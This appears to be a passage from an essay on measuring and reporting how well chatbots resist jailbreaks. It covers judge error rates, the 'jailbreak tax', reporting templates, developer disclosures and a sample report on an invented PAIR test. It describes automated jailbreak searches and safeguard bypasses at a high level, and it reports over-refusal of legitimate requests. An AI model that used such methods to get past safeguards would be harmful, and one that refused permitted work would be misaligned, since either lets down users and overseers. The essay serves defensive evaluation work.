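Rescoring the saved replies with a better judge will recover many missed successes, but not the jailbreaks that the search would have found with better feedback. The judge used during the search therefore also has to be good.

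### Repeated samples and long replies

Beyer and colleagues distinguish attacks that settle on one prompt and test it once from attacks that keep trying until something works. The second kind gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and testers draw 50 harmless replies to a prompt, it will flag at least one about 39% of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend allowing for the judge's error rate and having people check the flagged replies.

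The two jailbreaks in the invented test might be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 4,500 would produce about two in 9,000. At its 7% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard would have wrongly flagged about 630 replies in PAIR's test of Claude 2.1, but it flagged none. Plain refusals are evidently much easier to judge than the replies in the labelled set, about 40% of which were jailbreaks. The miss rate from that set may not apply to a well-defended model either, because the model's few harmful replies may be harder to recognise.

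False positives are easy to correct in a robustness test because people can read a few flagged replies in minutes, so testers can use a judge that flags too much. They should also sample several replies to each prompt, at the temperature real users get, to catch failures that occur only some of the time.

The judge should also see the whole reply, not just the first 150 tokens as in PAIR's original tests. Beyer and colleagues found no standard limit on reply length in the literature and recommend letting the target model finish its reply, as it would for a real user. FAR.AI set limits from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the model. At the 8,192 limit, it found that the reply may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

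The choice of judge can change the ranking of attacks and models as well as their scores. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges over nearly 5.3 million replies, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They suggest reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

### Partial and useless answers

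Many early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless to an attacker. StrongREJECT is a 2024 method that scores refusals as zero and other replies by how specific and convincing they are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested StrongREJECT and five other judges on 730 human-labelled replies from two datasets.

One set contained 330 replies without outright refusals, of which 73 were jailbreaks. The number of errors follows from the published accuracy and other scores:

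| Judge | Harmless replies flagged, of 257 | Jailbreaks missed, of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 30 | 18 |

JADES divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, while JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been correct on 78%. Testers who claim robustness should ask for the miss rate, because a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss many real failures.

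Mu's results may not hold for replies from current chatbots, because the target models were GPT-4o mini and older systems. Each set of replies came from a team that had built one of the six judges. Mu also ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so the results don't show how those five perform in their original setups.

Mu's other set had a third label for partly successful replies, which the study counted as jailbreaks. That suits a robustness claim, because an attacker may be able to piece together a full answer from several partial ones. A study that required a complete answer would count the same replies as passes. Testers can make this choice clear by reporting partial and full answers separately.

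### Whether jailbroken answers are less capable

Even a detailed answer may be wrong, and judges usually lack the expertise to tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of normal accuracy that is lost:

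tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

PAIR caused one of the largest accuracy losses of the eight attacks. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy, which would reduce a normal score of 94% to about 8%. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy. The loss was no smaller on a model with 405 billion parameters. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team disguised mathematics problems as harmful requests and relied on the model's own safety training, the loss reached 26%.

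Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. The average capability loss fell from 33.1% on Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. With the automated attack by Davies and colleagues that beat deployed classifiers, the loss on this version of Opus was only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

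The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. None of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested needed a language model to write it, so they didn't test PAIR, whose attacker can distort a question while disguising it. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. Their study is therefore the better guide to what a careful attacker could get from a current model. Nikolić and colleagues show how misleading a PAIR run can be.

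Even the strongest model still performed somewhat worse when jailbroken, especially on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test with a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training performed 40% worse on average with jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues studied only one family of models, and Anthropic's current classifiers block most of their jailbreaks.

In a robustness test, an answer that complies but is wrong should still count as a failure of the safeguards. PAIR may have caused the error by distorting the question, and another attack might get a correct answer. Testers can report how often the target complied and, separately, how often its answer was good enough to use.

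### Which refusals people should read again

People can catch some of the judge's misses by re-reading replies it scored as refusals. Reading all 9,000 is rarely practical, and choosing them purely at random is inefficient. If only one of the 90 replies on a behaviour is harmful, reading three at random would find it only one time in 30.

Testers would do better to start with the most suspicious reply for each behaviour. They can rank the full replies with a second judge that has a different design and is set to flag too much. Long replies, replies on which the two judges disagree, and replies that open with a refusal and then keep going are also worth checking. If this ranking puts a missed jailbreak first 80% of the time and people read the top reply for each behaviour, the effective miss rate falls from 47% to 9.4%.

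| Apparent refusals re-read in a clean search | Number | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.6% |
| Three random replies per behaviour | 300 | 5.4% |
| The most suspicious reply per behaviour | 100 | 3.3% |

The 80% is an assumption, but testers can measure the actual rate. They can take 50 known jailbroken replies from a positive control, plant each among the refusals for a similar behaviour, and count how often the ranking puts it first. If the rate is near 80%, this would estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. Some of the planted replies should look like refusals, or the ranking will seem better than it is.

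The 300 random replies, 30 from each category, are still worth reading because both judges may miss the same kinds of harmful reply. If none of the 300 is harmful, at most about 1% of the cleared replies are missed jailbreaks. That could still be up to 90 in the whole log, so the random sample is mainly useful for finding kinds of harmful reply that the ranking misses.

Reading the 100 suspicious replies and the 300 random ones would take one person just under seven hours at a minute each. The readers shouldn't know the judge's verdicts, and the team should mix in some replies that the judge flagged so that the readers don't come to expect a refusal every time. A second person should read borderline replies, and a specialist should read technical ones. If the readers confirm that the judge missed a jailbreak, the team should count it as a failure, read the other replies for that behaviour,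 and search the whole log for similar ones.

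## How to report coverage and effort

Suppose two teams run the invented test, get the same two harmful replies and both report "no systematic failures". One team used a judge that misses nearly half of all jailbreaks and didn't re-read any replies, while the other checked the most suspicious refusal for every behaviour by hand. The second team's result is much stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell that from the phrase alone.

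### What a reader needs

To weigh a clean result, a reader has to judge how likely the test was to find a failure if the model had one. Each item in this list helps with that judgment.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, how testers reached it, and which safeguards were on | The result applies only to that combination |
| Start and end dates | The developer may have changed the safeguards since |
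| Behaviours, and where they came from | The limit covers only similar requests, and developers can train on public lists |
| Attack classes tried and left out | Leaving out a class can only make the model look safer |
| Attacker model, and how often it refused to write a prompt | A weak or unwilling attacker can produce a zero by itself |
| Query budget per behaviour, and total prompts sent | A success rate means little without the number of attempts |
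| Judge, its miss rate and its false-alarm rate | Missed jailbreaks look like refusals |
| Repetitions, and the target's temperature | Occasional failures show up only in repeated samples |
| Testers' number, skill, hours and access | "Nobody found anything" depends on who was looking |
| What people and the search shared | Shared ideas, lists or judges make two clean results partly the same evidence |
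| Threshold for "systematic", and when the team set it | A team can always find a rule that it passes after seeing the results |
| Every isolated failure | Readers can then apply a stricter rule of their own |
| Positive-control results | They show whether the test could find failures at all |
| Fixes made during the test | Part of the effort may have gone into a version that no longer exists |

The first two rows matter because a model's name doesn't identify what a team tested, and even the month may be too vague. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores changed from one day to the next. It takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around their models.

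A jailbreak report needs a brief statement near the top of which configuration was tested and what the results don't reflect. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured hacking ability, not resistance to jailbreaks, but its abstract includes this kind of statement. It explains that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

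The range of requests tested should be equally prominent. Davies's team needed hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but minutes for other harmful requests. Davies says readers can overlook this difference when a model looks very robust in its system card and people post examples of its toxic output soon after release. The system card and the examples can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

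A report should give the number of successes and attempts behind each percentage, because the uncertainty depends on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which deals with attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, reports that the average attack success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% in an internal adaptive test. If 0.2% were one success in 500 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 0.95%. If it were 20 in 10,000, the limit would be about 0.29%. The model and the safeguards also both changed between the two measurements. The 54.0% rate is for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and the 0.2% rate is for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards, so the two percentages alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

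By contrast, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports both numbers. PAIR succeeded in 333 of 4,346 attempts against Opus 4.8, so readers can calculate a 95% interval of roughly 6.9% to 8.5%, or a wider one if they think the requests are too similar to count as independent.

The query budget belongs in the same sentence as the attack success rate. According to iAfrica, prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks" in Gray Swan's tracker. Without the quoted words, a reader might compare that figure with a rate from a single attempt. Damianakis and Psounis report success at each number of attempts, so a reader can also see whether the rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

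### What current proposals ask for

Several groups have proposed ways to make safety reports more informative. Kaur offers a template for reporting red-team tests that find no failures. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, published a method for classifying jailbreaks in February 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

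| Proposal | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur's template | Trial unit, exact counts, limits, correlation between results, success on a positive control | Judge's errors, dates, safeguards, testers' hours, fixes |
| MLCommons' method | Attack classes, rules for choosing variants, results with and without the attack, judge's performance on each class | Conversations, human testing |
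| GovAI's recommendations, in summary | Results for each deployment, refusals of harmless prompts, how easily people can bypass safeguards, reassessment after new findings | Query budgets, testers' hours |
| Anthropic's severity scale | Seriousness of each jailbreak found | Effort behind a clean result |

Kaur's template is the most demanding on statistics. A developer fills in its 22 fields once for each model and category of harm, and in one field states the strongest claim that the numbers support. If the search in the invented test had found no failures in 100 behaviours, the developer could claim only an upper limit on the failure rate. The next stronger claim, that the result halves the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, requires 138 trials without a failure.

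Kaur's claim that developers already hold all the data the template requires seems optimistic. One field records how often the attack succeeds against a model already known to be acceptable, which Kaur admits is hard to measure. Another records how closely the test requests resemble each kind of real use, including deliberate attacks. A developer might work this out from its own logs, but an outside evaluator usually couldn't.

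The lack of a field for the judge is harder to understand. Kaur argues that changing the scoring rule changes the measured failure rate even when the model stays the same, yet the template has no field for the rule or how often it goes wrong. A developer could complete all 22 fields and still leave out about half of the items listed above.

MLCommons' method would fill the gap on coverage. It sorts attacks into families by how they manipulate the model, so a report could state which families the search never tried. It also has testers check the judge separately on each family, because a judge with good overall accuracy can still do badly on one of them.

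MLCommons wants each attack to belong to exactly one category, so that two teams label it the same way. But Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of prompt injections in which the median template from curated collections combined three techniques from two classes. If a team files such an attack under one class, its report will show the other as untested. Listing every technique would be more accurate, though teams would probably disagree more often about the labels.

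*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), an earlier MLCommons draft benchmark, gives more detail on record-keeping. It lists the records an auditor should receive, including the random seeds, the judge's settings, and a log of every prompt and reply with its time, model version and attack settings. A second team could use this log to rescore the whole test with a better judge.

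Goel and colleagues' main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack. It separates the harm due to jailbreaks from requests that the model would have answered anyway. But the gap alone can be misleading. Suppose attacks reduce one chatbot's safe replies from 99% to 91% and another's from 75% to 70%. The second has the smaller gap, yet it gives harmful replies more than three times as often under attack. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting grades for both conditions.

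GovAI focuses more on the product people use. A developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI wants a separate result for each major deployment. It also asks how often safeguards block harmless prompts. GovAI recommends reporting how easily someone can bypass a safeguard, but this would be more useful with a standard unit. One developer might report hours of expert work and another the number of queries, and readers couldn't compare the results.

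Anthropic's scale helps with a different item on the list, the isolated failures. It can show whether a single jailbreak was trivial or dangerous, but it doesn't apply when testing finds no jailbreaks. Its levels also depend on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A report that quotes a severity level should therefore state when it was assigned.

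Official guidance asks for some of the same information in more general terms. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps developers show they are meeting their legal duties. It asks developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and what access and resources the evaluators had. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

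A random sample of replies would reveal little about a search that found almost nothing harmful. If two of about 9,000 replies are harmful, a random sample of five has roughly a one in 900 chance of including either. The suspicious refusals that people re-read would be a more useful sample.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, is also voluntary and even broader. It recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, and the limits on how far their results generalise, but doesn't specify how to report a jailbreak test. Goel and colleagues argue that their list of records would provide evidence for all four parts of the framework. A developer could probably satisfy either document without publishing the judge's miss rate or the number of hours people spent testing.

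### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Together, they gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, probably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328. None of them described how far the results depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it includes no disclosures for models released in 2026.

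A more detailed comparison suggests that developers could disclose more without much difficulty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then used it to examine reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. If one developer can publish a detail, its competitors probably have no strong reason to withhold it. These benchmarks test what models know, though, and details of how safeguards fail may be more sensitive.

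System cards from late 2026 report some items better than others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card separates static jailbreak tests from multi-turn ones, so readers can see which kinds of attack the company tried. It also mentions the fixes that followed OpenAI's own searches, but not how many outside testers took part or how many hours they worked.

OpenAI's later system cards don't all use the same headings. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) again has a separate heading for multi-turn tests, while *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a single heading for jailbreaks. A fixed set of headings would make successive models easier to compare, and an empty heading would show that OpenAI had skipped a test.

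OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with fixes. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the models were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra in the first tests.

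OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the setback, but to judge the final result, readers need to know the success rates before and after the adjustment and which version the outside testers attacked. If they attacked the earlier version, their findings may make the released one look worse than it is. If OpenAI tuned the refusals on their attacks and then reran them, the improvement may not extend to new attacks.

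The adjustment also shows why GovAI wants figures for harmless prompts. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on cybersecurity help and acknowledged that they would limit some legitimate research. Without knowing how often the model refuses legitimate requests, a reader can't tell how much of an improvement comes from recognising harmful requests and how much from refusing more of everything.

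Anthropic states that it has no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1. This gives a clear severity threshold, unlike the phrase "no systematic failures". The statement would be much easier to evaluate if it also reported how many less severe jailbreaks were found and how much effort went into searching for them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* comes closer to what a reader needs. It reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for two of its four models. The estimate is doubtful, but readers can check and dispute the claim because it specifies the kind of failure FAR.AI looked for and gives a figure for the effort.

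Readers should also know who paid for a test. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI developers as well as its public tracker. It funds the public tests itself, keeps editorial control over them and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove a conflict of interest, and wants independent evaluators to assess whether a test's design supports its conclusion.

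### Whether the details help attackers

A full report could help attackers. They could start with the attack classes it lists as untested, and if the developer's filters use a model similar to the judge, the judge's miss rate for each category may show what those filters overlook. A skilled person can sometimes rebuild a successful attack from even a short description.

This is a good reason to withhold some items, but most of the list would be of little use to an attacker. Dates, query budgets, testers' hours and failure counts don't explain how to jailbreak a model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers' methods and results for biological tests are often very opaque. Epoch AI accepts that developers may be trying to avoid spreading dangerous information, but doubts that this is the only reason.

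A list of untested attack classes probably saves an experienced attacker only a little time, because public taxonomies already include the main ones and anyone with a script can try them all. The list is much more useful to buyers and regulators, who may otherwise assume that the test covered everything. If the developer thinks an untested class is too dangerous to mention, it should test that class before release.

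Publishing a working jailbreak prompt can raise its severity rating even if the model hasn't changed, because Anthropic's draft scale gives a public jailbreak the full score for discoverability and gives zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Anthropic notes that the security community has long favoured responsible disclosure because it helps defenders more than attackers. That benefit is smaller for a chatbot, because only the developer can repair it, whereas many companies may have to repair a flaw in software they all use. Hardly anyone besides the chatbot's developer therefore needs the exact prompt.

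Under tiered disclosure, the public gets the counts, limits, dates and broad attack classes, and the developer also gets the prompts that worked so it can fix the failures. A regulator or vetted auditor can inspect the full logs. The EU code is similar. Developers give the AI Office a full report and, where needed, publish a shorter version that can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards.

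The developer shouldn't necessarily see everything. SecureBio gives developers overall statistics from its evaluations so that they can't optimise for specific tasks, and it keeps some tasks entirely private. Jailbreak testers could also keep part of their list of requests private. They would give the developer every successful prompt, but not the unpublished requests that the model refused, because they need those for the next round.

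The weakness of tiers is that the public has to trust whoever holds the withheld records. A developer could hide an embarrassing result by labeling it sensitive. Testers can reduce this risk by listing each item they withhold, why they withhold it and who holds it. They can also publish a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the prompts, but it lets an auditor confirm later that the log hasn't changed since the report came out. Goel and colleagues include hashes in their list of records.

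A regular channel for restricted findings would also help officials. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that after Fable's public release, US officials heard concerns about the robustness of its safeguards informally and improvised a response. A report with agreed headings and a named recipient would have given them a firmer basis for that response.

### A one-page report on the invented test

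The testers could publish the report below in place of "no systematic failures". The details it adds to the running example are all invented. The main limit starts at 6.2%, for two failures in 100 behaviours. It rises to 7.9% after allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within categories, and to about 10% after also allowing for a judge that misses a fifth of jailbreaks.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the chatbot, on its public website, with refusal training and classifiers on. Monitoring was on, but the developer agreed not to suspend the testers' accounts. |
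| Dates and fixes | 9 to 11 November 2026. The developer made no changes during the test. |
| Testers | An outside firm, which the developer paid. |
| Behaviours | 100 requests from a public list, ten in each of ten categories. The developer may have trained on them. The chatbot refused all 100 without a jailbreak. It also refused 4 of 100 harmless requests on the same topics. |
| Search | PAIR, using an open attacker model with its refusals removed. It ran 30 streams of three rounds, with at most 90 prompts per behaviour and 8,924 in total. Replies were full length, at the website's usual temperature. |
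| People | Three security engineers and two beginners, for eight hours each. They could hold conversations, and they saw refusals but not the reasons for them. |
| Shared between people and search | The behaviours and the judge. The people had read the PAIR paper but did not see the search's results. |
| Judge | A language model that missed 20 of 100 known jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 harmless replies. Two people read every flagged reply. Nobody re-read the refusals. |
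| Positive control | The same search broke 84 of 100 behaviours on an older open model. The five people did not attempt a control. |
| Threshold, set before the test | A failure is systematic if the prompt works in at least 5 of 50 repeats and on at least half of the behaviours in its category. |
| Findings | The search got harmful replies on two behaviours, a phishing email and a piece of health misinformation. Both readers agreed that the replies were harmful. Neither prompt worked again in 50 repeats. The five people found nothing. |
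| Limits, at 95% confidence | This search would get harmful help with at most about 10% of similar requests. Each successful prompt works at most about 6% of the time. At most 45% of similar testers would succeed in eight hours. |
| Not tested | Images, files, tools and languages other than English. Automated conversations. Attackers trained against this chatbot. Specialists, or anyone working for longer than eight hours. Unpublished requests. Either successful prompt on other behaviours. |
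| Withheld | The two prompts and the full log. The developer has both, and an auditor can inspect them on request. The firm has published a hash of the log. |

If a press release has room for only one sentence, it could read: "An automated search got harmful replies to two of 100 requests, but neither reply recurred, and five people got no harmful replies in 40 hours of testing in English without images." This is longer than "no systematic failures", but readers would learn that the chatbot failed twice and that nobody tested it with images.
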